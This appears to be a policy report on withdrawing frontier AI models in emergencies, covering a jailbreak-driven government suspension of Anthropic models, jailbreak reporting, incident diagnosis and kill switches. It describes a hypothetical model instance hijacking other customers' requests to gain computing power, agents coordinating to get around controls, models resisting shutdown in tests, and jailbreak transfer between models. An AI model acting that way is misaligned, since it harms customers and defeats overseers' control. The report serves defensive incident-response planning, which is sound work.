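Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, about a day after the government's warning. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the directive arrived.

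### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

The government barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, but it did not order Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person never leaves the country.

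Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An account may have a name, a payment method and a network address, but none of these proves citizenship. Because the order took effect immediately, the company suspended both models for all users.

Checking the nationality of account holders would not have been enough, because some customers had connected their own software to Fable. Greenberg Traurig noted that the rule could cover internal tools and automated agents as well as people logging in directly. A French engineer might use Fable through her employer's internal software, for example, and Anthropic would receive only a request from the employer.

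Nationality is also a poor predictor of whether someone will misuse a model. If Anthropic could have enforced the rule exactly, a hospital's security team in Germany would have lost access while an American criminal kept it. Limiting what users could ask for would have fitted the reported threat better. Fable could already send requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have sent all programming work there while it improved the filter. Programmers would have lost a strong tool, but people who used Fable for other work could have continued.

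### The government's reasons

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the most detailed explanation by a named person. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner had found a way through the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's abilities. He said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. According to him, the government wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

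Sacks argued that any bypass giving people access to a cyberweapon is serious, and that Anthropic had wanted Mythos regulated as one. But he described his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so even this on-the-record version is partly second-hand.

An unnamed official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not reach the bar set by Mythos. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said that Anthropic had dismissed the problem and could have avoided the order by fixing it or pausing access. A reasonable argument for this view is that if only safeguards separate the public from an exceptionally capable hacking model, any hole in them needs attention before anyone knows how large it is. Pausing a model that has been out for three days also disrupts customers less than pausing one they have relied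 on for a year.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report, cites one unnamed person who said the government acted partly because it also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it got access or how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls, and that the company bars the use of its products from within China. Financial Express writes that the suspected group may have used the jailbreak Amazon found, but Albergotti did not report this.

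The government lifted the controls after Anthropic built a better filter for Fable. That filter would not have blocked an outsider who had gained access to Mythos itself, so the suspicion of such access may have been secondary or unfounded. The two sides could also have dealt with it privately.

The government and Anthropic were already in dispute. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the June order. Kahn relays an unnamed source's claim, reported in Axios, that Anthropic may have helped to provoke the order by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". This evidence is too weak to establish a political motive.

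### Whether the finding justified a withdrawal

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things without being jailbroken. On the day of the order, it said it had confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models had the abilities shown in the report. In later tests, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

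About 100 security professionals sided with Anthropic in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer now at the security company Corridor. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that the controls took useful tools away from defenders while Chinese models were catching up. Moussouris, who also signed, warned that foreign and open-weight systems beyond the reach of US controls would soon have similar abilities.

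Anthropic replied that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, which is a strong argument because withdrawing a model prevents little harm when attackers can do as well with another. But the researchers had used publicly known flaws and ones they had planted, and weaker models may find those much more easily than the flaws whose discovery makes Mythos dangerous. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the flaws in the report. A better test would give Fable and its competitors the same "fix this code" request on code with difficult, unpublished flaws, and compare what each finds.

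Anthropic also warned that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if one narrow jailbreak were enough to force any model's withdrawal, because every safeguard in use has weaknesses of this kind. The official who spoke to Axios described a standard that applied only to models at or above the level of Mythos. It would not affect most releases, but it would still stop the most capable ones unless the government tolerated some narrow jailbreaks.

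The public evidence supports a quick repair and perhaps a short pause of some of Fable's functions, but not suspending both models worldwide for more than two weeks. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic was also wrong to refuse to pause. The company had a capable replacement ready, and a voluntary pause could have given both sides time to test the finding.

### What customers lost and how the models returned

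Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most Fable users could switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but after three days few of them had probably come to depend on it. Companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model were more exposed. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for software that did this, and to check whether contracts, data rules or their own testing requirements allowed them to switch models. Glasswing partners probably lost more than ordinary users, because they had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers could.

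On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because Anthropic knew who Mythos 5's users were and could admit them one organisation at a time.

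The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, and customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterwards. When Fable 5 returned, The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to vetted US organisations.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But the new filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming and sent them to Opus 4.8. This rise in false alarms partly supports Moussouris's prediction that any attempt to stop the behaviour would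 make the model worse for defenders.

Some users complained that Fable had become worse at programming and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology filter to allow more harmless uses. It said it had started with a very broad filter to avoid delaying Fable's release by weeks or months.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also agreed to report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its new defences for testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments expanded on nearly two years of cooperation. Anthropic also supported binding rules, provided they applied equally to all leading developers and followed a transparent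 process.

### How researchers report jailbreaks

It is not clear when Amazon first told Anthropic about its finding. But a large company can reach senior officials in a way that an independent researcher cannot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, researchers must be accepted into a programme and sign an agreement not to discuss their findings without permission. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws.

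In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Publishing the jailbreak would have put pressure on the company, but it would also have given the jailbreak to anyone who wanted such instructions.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the channel but noted that reports are unpaid and that it does not cover chemical or biological weapons. They suspect that Anthropic treats hacking differently because of outside pressure rather than greater risk.

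Anthropic has also drafted a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on four things: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other three. For example, a jailbreak that revealed the serious software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

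On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would presumably score zero too, but officials might reasonably hesitate to accept that result from the company whose product it concerns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse, similar to one that has handled ordinary software flaws since 1988. It would grade each report, alert the government and all affected companies, and allow a limited time for repairs before publication. Anthropic had compared Fable with GPT-5.5 by the evening of the order, so a neutral body with access to both models could probably have done the same before the government decided.

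## Telling the threats apart and deciding how far to withdraw

A provider often has to act before it knows what kind of threat it faces. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with "Model D", an invented incident that looks like a software bug for most of a night. By contrast, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, the two sides at least agreed that they were dealing with a jailbreak.

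### The Model D incident

Customers have been using Model D, an advanced language model with internet access, through its API for a week. They can mark each answer as satisfactory or not. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of answers are unrelated to the prompts, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%.

The cause, which nobody yet knows, is a single instance that a user has asked to develop a universal antiviral drug. It has worked out that it needs more computing power than it has, so it breaks into the channel that carries other customers' requests, replaces some of the requests with pieces of its own research, and reads the results. Those customers receive answers to the research questions instead of their own.

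The developer's round-the-clock security team soon notices the jump in bad ratings, and some larger customers also report problems. When the share of unsatisfactory answers reaches 3%, the API automatically closes to everyone except a few essential customers.

That limit is less sensitive than it sounds, because only about one in ten of the wrong answers reaches a person who could rate it. The rest go straight into other software. If the limit counts all answers, the fault can add at most 1.5 percentage points when 15% of answers are wrong, and 3 points when 30% are. Ordinary complaints would cause the limit to be reached sooner, but users who don't rate answers would delay it.

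The essential customers still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. The team finds that these answers all concern biological data. A few customers confirm that they sent no requests about it, and by 5 a.m. the team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team leader consults the playbook and decides that the risk, the scale of the problem and the unknown cause justify an emergency shutdown without their approval. The team also alerts its contacts in government and at the companies that supply the computing power.

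Technical tests later show that Model D itself was responsible. The developer keeps it switched off, cancels plans to fine-tune it, and refuses to replace it with an earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same. It also asks other developers to keep comparable models off the internet until someone has designed a test for this behaviour. It counts a model as comparable if training it took more than 70% of the computing power used to train Model D.

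The team was right to shut the service down before it knew the cause, because an outsider with control over customers' requests would have been reason enough. The diagnosis mattered more for choosing a replacement. If an outsider had been responsible, the developer could have secured the channel and restored the same model.

Leaving the essential customers on a service the team knew was faulty is harder to defend. An emergency service would probably have been safer with human operators or older software for those few hours. An earlier model would have helped only if its requests travelled by a different channel, because the rogue instance could have hijacked any requests sent through the same one.

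The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused similar confusion. OpenAI had treated the failure of its package store as a fault in one component. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system, but Hugging Face did not know whether the system ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. So Hugging Face suspected misuse and OpenAI saw a security flaw, while the cause was a group of model instances acting together.

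### Early signs and how to check them

In the first hours, engineers can look at when the trouble began, whether it moves from agent to agent, which accounts it affects, and what the odd behaviour has in common. The experiments and incidents of recent years suggest roughly this pattern:

| Threat | Timing | Spread between agents | Accounts affected | Shared odd behaviour | Check that separates it |
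|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned instances acting together | No clear link to an update, but may follow a new model or harder tasks | Along any channel that instances share, even an unofficial one | Unrelated accounts or test runs | Seeking access or computing power beyond what the task allows | Look for messages between instances, then cut the channel and repeat the task |
| Jailbreak worm | No link to an update | From each agent to those that read its output | Agents that exchange messages or read the same pages | The same instruction in many agents' inputs and files | Give the suspect text to a clean instance and see whether it obeys and copies the text |
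| Backdoor | Sudden, perhaps on a certain date, long after release | None needed | Anyone whose input contains the trigger | One narrow behaviour that nothing in the input asks for | Run the input with and without the suspected trigger, on this model and an unrelated one |
| Bug with no attacker | Usually soon after a change to the model, software or traffic | None | Those on one server, platform or version | Errors that serve no purpose | Replay the requests on the previous version or on other servers |
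| Attack by untraceable users | No link to an update, though a stronger model may attract attackers | None | Accounts that may share payment methods, addresses or active hours | Normal answers, with harm appearing at the victims | Compare the victims' records with requests from many accounts at once |

Checking for a bug first makes sense because bugs are common and replaying requests takes little effort. The engineers should replay the requests many times, since some faults appear only some of the time. A fault that spoils 15% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 19 replays, but one that spoils 0.8% needs about 375 replays for the same chance.

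Any of these signs can mislead. Anthropic's 2025 routing bug clustered by account, as misuse would. A backdoor triggered by long conversations can look like a random bug. In the Model D case, a replay on a separate server would have produced normal answers, and the engineers might have cleared the model and blamed the software. The useful check was to compare the requests customers sent with those the instances received. The team did this by asking customers, but a developer that keeps both records could do it much faster.

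Checking can also do harm. If an attacker notices that the provider is blocking his requests, he may change accounts before anyone has found his other ones. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes let an intruder carry on for a while to learn who he is and what he wants. Waiting would be reckless in a case like Model D, where the share of wrong answers doubled in an hour.

Investigators will probably also need an AI model to read the records, and should choose it in advance. Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A provider that has just withdrawn its best model could also need another model, because it should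 not rely on a suspect model to investigate itself.

### Choosing the response with the lowest expected loss

Even good checks take time. Companies have needed anything from hours to weeks to find ordinary bugs, so a provider will usually have to choose a response while several explanations are still possible. One way to do so is to estimate the expected loss from each response and pick the lowest:

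expected loss = p(1 − e)H + C

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, H is the harm a real threat would cause if the provider did nothing, e is the share of that harm the response would prevent, and C is the loss the response itself causes, whether or not the threat is real. If the provider does nothing, e and C are both zero, so the expected loss is pH.

Software companies already make less drastic decisions this way. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) describes a method for launching a change only if the expected loss from launching it is lower than the expected loss from rolling it back.

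As a hypothetical example, suppose a threat would do $2 billion of harm if it were real. Switching to a fallback model prevents 70% of the harm and costs $8 million in lost business and disruption. A full shutdown prevents 90% and costs $50 million. If p is the probability that the threat is real, the expected losses in millions of dollars are 2,000p for doing nothing, 600p + 8 for the fallback and 200p + 50 for the shutdown.

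| Probability that the threat is real | Do nothing | Fallback model | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | **$6 million** | $9.8 million | $50.6 million |
| 5% | $100 million | **$38 million** | $60 million |
| 30% | $600 million | $188 million | **$110 million** |

To find where one response overtakes another, we set their losses equal. A stronger response b is better than a weaker response a when

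p > (C_b − C_a) / [(e_b − e_a)H]

The fallback is therefore better than doing nothing when p exceeds 8/1,400, or about 0.6%. The shutdown is better than the fallback when p exceeds 42/400, or 10.5%. With this much harm at stake, the provider should switch to the fallback on quite weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to shut everything down.

New evidence can quickly move p across these thresholds. Suppose the Model D team had used the same figures and, at 2 a.m., had put the chance of a hostile takeover at 1%, since most faults of this kind are bugs. That estimate would already favour the fallback. The team then finds that every stray answer concerns biology. If a takeover is 50 times as likely as an accidental mix-up to produce this pattern, the odds of a takeover rise from 1:99 to 50:99. That makes p about 34%, so the team should shut the service down.

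The value of e depends on which threat is real. Returning to the previous version may prevent nearly all the harm from a faulty update but almost none from attackers who can use the older model just as well. When several threats are possible, the provider can calculate p(1 − e)H for each, sum the results and add C once.

Doubts about the fallback model also favour a shutdown. If the older model might misbehave in the same way as Model D, so that switching to it would prevent only 20% of the harm, a shutdown becomes the better choice once the probability reaches 3%, instead of 10.5%.

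The formula also gives a reason to stop an internal test much sooner than a public service. If interrupting a test costs $100,000, the possible harm is $50 million, and stopping would prevent 90% of it, the developer should stop at any probability of harm above about 0.2%. By this reasoning, OpenAI should have stopped its ExploitGym run after the alert of 27 June, even if staff saw only a small chance that it was serious.

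### Where the rule can go wrong

Nobody can measure p during an unprecedented incident, but the provider only needs to know whether p is above or below a threshold. With the figures above, a team that can only place p between 1% and 8% should use the fallback. If the range is 5% to 20%, the answer is less clear. Shutting down would cost $22 million more than the fallback if p is 5%, but $38 million less if p is 20%. A team with no reason to favour either end of the range should lean towards shutting down.

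The estimate of H can matter just as much. If the threat would do $200 million of harm instead of $2 billion, the fallback is worthwhile only above 5.7%, and the full shutdown is never worthwhile. People who want to keep a model running could easily justify it by choosing a low figure. The provider should therefore set rough values for H, e and C before an incident, with advice from people who do not depend on the model's revenue.

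The formula also leaves out time. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. Suppose the $2 billion of harm builds up evenly over 20 hours, or $100 million an hour, and p is 5%. Waiting an hour before switching to the fallback then costs 0.05 × 0.7 × $100 million, or $3.5 million on average. But if the team discovers during that hour that the alarm is false, it saves the $8 million cost of switching. The alarm is 95% likely to be false, so this saving is worth at most $7.6 million on average, and waiting pays only if the team has at least a 46% chance of learning within the hour whether the threat is real. If the harm grows faster each hour, as it would with a worm, waiting soon becomes a mistake.

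The provider can often avoid this choice. If the disruption from using the fallback builds up by the hour, the provider can switch immediately, investigate, and switch back if the alarm was false. It can also slow the system down. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that when a system acts faster than its overseers can follow, the operator should limit its speed or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up.

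Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the formula, which treats a 10% chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $200 million. A company might recover from the smaller loss but not the larger, and no payment reverses a death or recovers stolen model weights. The provider can usually reverse a withdrawal, which is a reason to withdraw somewhat earlier than the formula suggests. But withdrawal can also kill people if, for instance, a hospital depends on the model and has no substitute, so C can include irreversible harm too. Switching off may therefore not be the cautious choice for every customer.

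The calculation accounts for each false alarm separately, but not for their combined effect. If p is 1%, the rule favours the fallback, and a provider that follows it through 100 such alarms will spend $800 million to prevent $1.4 billion of harm. But 99 of those alarms will be false, and long before the hundredth, staff will have learned to ignore them and many customers will have left. O'Brien and colleagues recommend different thresholds for different responses, so that a weak signal triggers a mild response, such as a filter, and only a strong one leads to a shutdown.

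A more accurate alarm does not help much if the response to it is poor. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) examines alarms that stop an AI agent when it seems to be failing and restart it from the beginning. In one worked example, the same alarm lowers the agent's success rate by five percentage points if fresh starts never succeed, leaves it unchanged if they succeed 10% of the time, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time. By the same logic, a provider with no usable fallback may gain more from building one than from improving its alarms.

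The most serious weakness is that the provider may bear only a small share of the harm. Suppose it would bear 5%, or $100 million, but all the costs of its response. For the provider, the fallback is then worthwhile only above a probability of 11.4%, compared with 0.6% for society, and a full shutdown is never better than the fallback. The provider can do the calculation honestly and still act far too late. Scher feared this, and a tested fallback does not fix the problem because it lowers only C.

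### What to do in the first hours

Some decisions have to be automatic because a person would take too long. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidental catastrophic losses of control from those in which an AI system deliberately resists human control. For accidental ones, such as when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that are quick to reset, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. When a system deliberately resists, he recommends steps that people authorise one at a time and can escalate, because the system may adapt to each one.

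His division is useful for planning, but he doesn't explain how to detect and verify an incident, which a provider must do before it can tell which kind it faces. The July attack would also have been hard to classify, because the agents' coordination emerged by accident, yet they worked around OpenAI's controls much as a deliberate opponent would. Since the provider won't know at first which kind it faces, it makes sense to let the circuit-breaker act and determine intent later. In either case, Gruetzemacher warns, the provider must eliminate the threat before it relaxes its restrictions, or it will face the same emergency again.

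Staff also need permission to act. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. The Model D team could act at 5 a.m. because its playbook allowed it to. After the July attack, OpenAI found that the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. It is now defining which behaviour staff must report upwards, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get past another company's security. It also plans to specify who can pause an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

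Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes that the response team spend the first six hours preserving evidence before anyone settles on an explanation. The team would secure the logs, record the model version and the full sequence of prompts and answers, and pause access to the affected part of the service where possible. A preliminary report would then separate what the team saw from what it inferred, rank the competing explanations and record any disagreement. Xiyue presents this as an early proposal for others to criticise.

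The July attack supports the advice to preserve evidence. The credentials that led OpenAI to Hugging Face were among files its staff had preserved, and OpenAI might have taken longer to find the link if they had deleted everything. Preserving evidence need not delay a shutdown. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, leaves a stopped job's code running so investigators can still examine it.

Xiyue would also have an independent evaluator examine the evidence, because the developer has the best access to it and the strongest reasons to reach a convenient conclusion. Public officials would decide which costs society should accept. This division suits a slow investigation, but it could not have worked in the Model D case, where the team had about three hours and the executives were asleep. The provider has to make the first decision itself, and outsiders can then review whether to extend or reverse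 it.

The same applies to notifying the government. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, defines reporting as telling an authority about an incident after the event, within a set period, and response as containing the incident as it happens. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give providers at most 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify a government agency, which could then coordinate an emergency response. A day is too long to wait for help with something like Model D, but an early warning could protect other companies that run similar models.

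Xiyue expects silence to become difficult by the third day, because customers will have noticed the restrictions and started guessing why. The provider can tell the public that it has paused access, who is investigating and when to expect more news, without publishing details that would let others repeat the attack. Safety-critical customers cannot wait that long. O'Brien and colleagues want providers to contact these customers first, with a replacement already arranged.

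Few companies seem ready to do all this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and calls for tested playbooks for developers, their customers and regulators. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that companies vet outside experts in advance, rehearse emergencies regularly and review real ones without assigning blame, so that the people involved in a mistake will talk about it openly. An exercise based on Model D could start with only a rise in bad ratings at 2 a.m. and ask staff to decide what to check, whom to wake and what to switch off.

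## What withdrawal can and cannot stop

Even a well-rehearsed withdrawal removes only one provider's model from service. Honest customers lose access to it, but the attack that prompted the withdrawal may also work on the fallback model, and copies of the withdrawn model may be running on machines the provider cannot reach.

### When the fallback model has the same weakness

Scher warned that a jailbreak might also work on the weaker replacement. Researchers have since measured how often attacks transfer between models, and the rate depends heavily on the attack.

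The most encouraging evidence comes from *APort Vault* (2026), which tested attacks that try to make an AI agent send an unauthorized payment. It replayed every attack on 14 models. In the main part of the test, 73 attacks that unfolded over several messages beat at least one model. Of these, 33 beat only one model and none beat more than five. Based on these counts, if a company had replaced a beaten model with a random one of the other 13, the same attack would have worked again about 9% of the time. However, when the agents' own instructions required them to comply, 13 attacks beat 13 of the 14 models. A weakness in a customer's instructions will therefore remain after a switch to almost any other model.

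An attack that has worked on a strong model is more likely to work on other models than one that has worked on a weak model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of rerunning 2,679 successful injections from a public competition on 15 models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most resistant models, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others. Injections that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the least resistant, never worked on Opus 4.5.

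This makes fallback less effective, because an emergency withdrawal usually replaces a strong model with a weaker one. At those rates, switching would stop only 19–56% of the attacks. The range is based on 44 injections. Many of the other models came from different companies, so it doesn't directly measure what happens when a provider returns to its own older model.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer to a second model when it is strong against the first and the two models represent text internally in similar ways. Successive models from one provider are often closely related, so the most convenient fallback for a withdrawn model may also be among the most vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

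An older model can be easier to attack because developers could only train it to resist attacks they knew about, and attackers have had longer to study it. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, warns that weaker models without comparable safeguards face a higher risk once attackers can work on advanced ones. The most transferable method it compared worked on other models about 43% of the time on average. That method exploits many models' tendency to continue an answer that already begins with a word of agreement such as "sure".

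Older models are not always easier to jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting a jailbreak as universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It reports none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for the older Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. How much a company invests in safeguards therefore seems to matter more than a model's age. The result is mildly reassuring about Opus 4.8, which already answers the requests that Fable's filters block. However, if a provider had to withdraw a model because of a jailbreak, it would be one that such a search had missed, and the search could have missed one in the older model too.

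The provider can check whether the attack also works on the fallback model by replaying it there before moving anyone over, which should take minutes. If it works, the provider needs a filter or a different kind of fallback, such as the narrow AI systems and ordinary software Scher suggested. A program that only scores card payments for fraud cannot write malware, however the request is worded, but it also cannot replace a model that does many jobs. Replaying the attack doesn't help with a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, and an older model may have the same backdoor.

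### Copies that the provider cannot switch off

Fallback helps mainly while AI systems are "contained," Scher's term for running on servers that people control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were contained because, as far as OpenAI has reported, the model directing them stayed on the company's machines.

A provider can only partly contain agents built with software such as OpenClaw, because the agent software runs elsewhere and the model may too. If the provider hosts the model and withdraws it, the agent stops until its owner connects another one.

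Withdrawing the hosted version of a model does not stop anyone who has a copy of the stolen weights and enough chips to run them. If the stolen model is good at hacking but otherwise behaves as intended, withdrawal could backfire, because security teams would lose access to the model while the thieves kept it.

The same is true of open-weight models, and they limit how long withdrawing a closed model can be useful against attackers. If they stay four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks, as AISI found in 2026, a closed model withdrawn three months after its release has about one to four months of its advantage left. After that, attackers can download a model with similar abilities, but honest customers are still without the model they were using. Scher wrote that the whole containment approach might become nearly useless if open models kept improving quickly and nobody controlled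 access to computing power.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay, lists six properties that make any system hard to switch off. The system may gain power too quickly for people to react, or people may not notice its power or harmful aims. It may lack a single point of failure. Other valuable things may depend on it, it may be able to defend itself, or it may copy itself and grow. The essay's examples from outside AI include computer viruses and established invasive species.

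Escaped systems are especially hard to stop because they can copy themselves and have no single point of failure. Suppose a rogue model has 1,000 copies on different machines and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one. On average they will miss ten, and any survivor could start copying itself again. To have a 95% chance of finding all 1,000, they would need about a 99.995% chance of finding each one. A hosted model is much easier to stop. Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, but a provider can cut off a hosted model's servers without the model's cooperation.

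Even with a kill switch that works perfectly, a provider cannot withdraw a hosted model in time if it doesn't notice the danger. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time.

### Options against a system already at large

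Once a dangerous model is running outside its provider's control, defenders can still target the resources it needs. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures for each of the four phases in China's system for handling emergencies.

| Phase | Measures proposed |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set safeguards in advance for each level of dangerous ability; share information about threats between companies; open direct reporting channels to government; agree on standard tests |
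| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests; have authorities and computing companies look for signs that a rogue AI is copying itself |
| Response | Suspend or restrict public and internal access to the model; suspend or restrict hardware; call in outside experts vetted beforehand to patch vulnerable systems |
| Evaluation and improvement | Investigate without assigning blame; update safety policies; rehearse past incidents and near misses |

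Two of the response measures go further than an ordinary withdrawal. Suspending internal access would cover cases like the July attack, in which the agents were a company's own test runs. Restricting hardware can stop a copy that has left the provider, because a model needs chips wherever it runs. A cloud company could shut down the machines a stolen model had rented, but it would first have to identify them, and it could do nothing about chips the thieves owned. The paper's main proposals concern prevention and warning, and the response measures are in an appendix.

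The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more thorough form of hardware control in 2024. Under its plan, advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence, so withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. Versions of the technology exist, but Axios reports that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to such chips would also have to agree to build the controls into all of them. The plan would not affect ordinary chips already in use. If a government or an intruder could abuse the licence system, they would also have a new way to switch off everyone else's AI.

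A company can also protect its own systems by revoking the passwords and permissions an agent uses. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. Revoking credentials works wherever the agent's model runs, so it can help even when no provider can withdraw the model. It does not stop the agent from looking for another victim, and the assurance that an agent cannot evade the block comes from Salesforce, which sells the product.

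If all of this failed, governments would be left with far more destructive choices. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three technical options against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The first was to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics below. The second was to shut down the global internet, and the third was to release specialised AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.

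An electromagnetic pulse would hit hospitals and power grids as well as data centres. An internet shutdown would interrupt payments, communications and hosted services everywhere. It would also need cooperation between many countries, and a copy on a machine that did not need the internet would keep running. Tools that hunt for copies would do less direct damage if they worked, but they would have to spread through other people's computers, so the defenders might lose control of them too. All three look like last resorts, so it is far more valuable to stop a model before anyone copies it.

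A tested fallback could help a little even at this stage. Scher argued that authorities could shut down entire data centres with less harm if essential services had something else to run on. The fallback would need to be in a different data centre.

### What recent outages show about the cost

Withdrawing a model also causes damage. Accidental outages give some idea of how much, because customers lose the same service either way.

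On 25 November 2026 ChatGPT had elevated errors for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). OpenAI had identified the problem by 11:49 UTC and was monitoring the service by 13:23, but the tracker did not record a return to normal until 16:13. UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) reports that OpenAI's status page listed the paid Business, Pro, Plus and Education plans among those affected. The failure was only partial, and the tracker's worst rating was that some users were reporting problems.

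IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that ChatGPT had further errors for about an hour on 30 November and again the next day, when users also had difficulty starting or resuming tasks in the coding agent Codex. Including the GPT-6 errors of 23 November, there were four disruptions in nine days.

An agent that fails during a task can do more harm than a chat that fails. Someone who cannot get an answer can wait or look it up, but an agent that stops halfway may leave files partly changed or an order placed twice. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in July and that 10 million people used its agents, who may or may not be included in the 900 million. If more users rely on agents, the harm from withdrawing a model will probably grow faster than the number of users.

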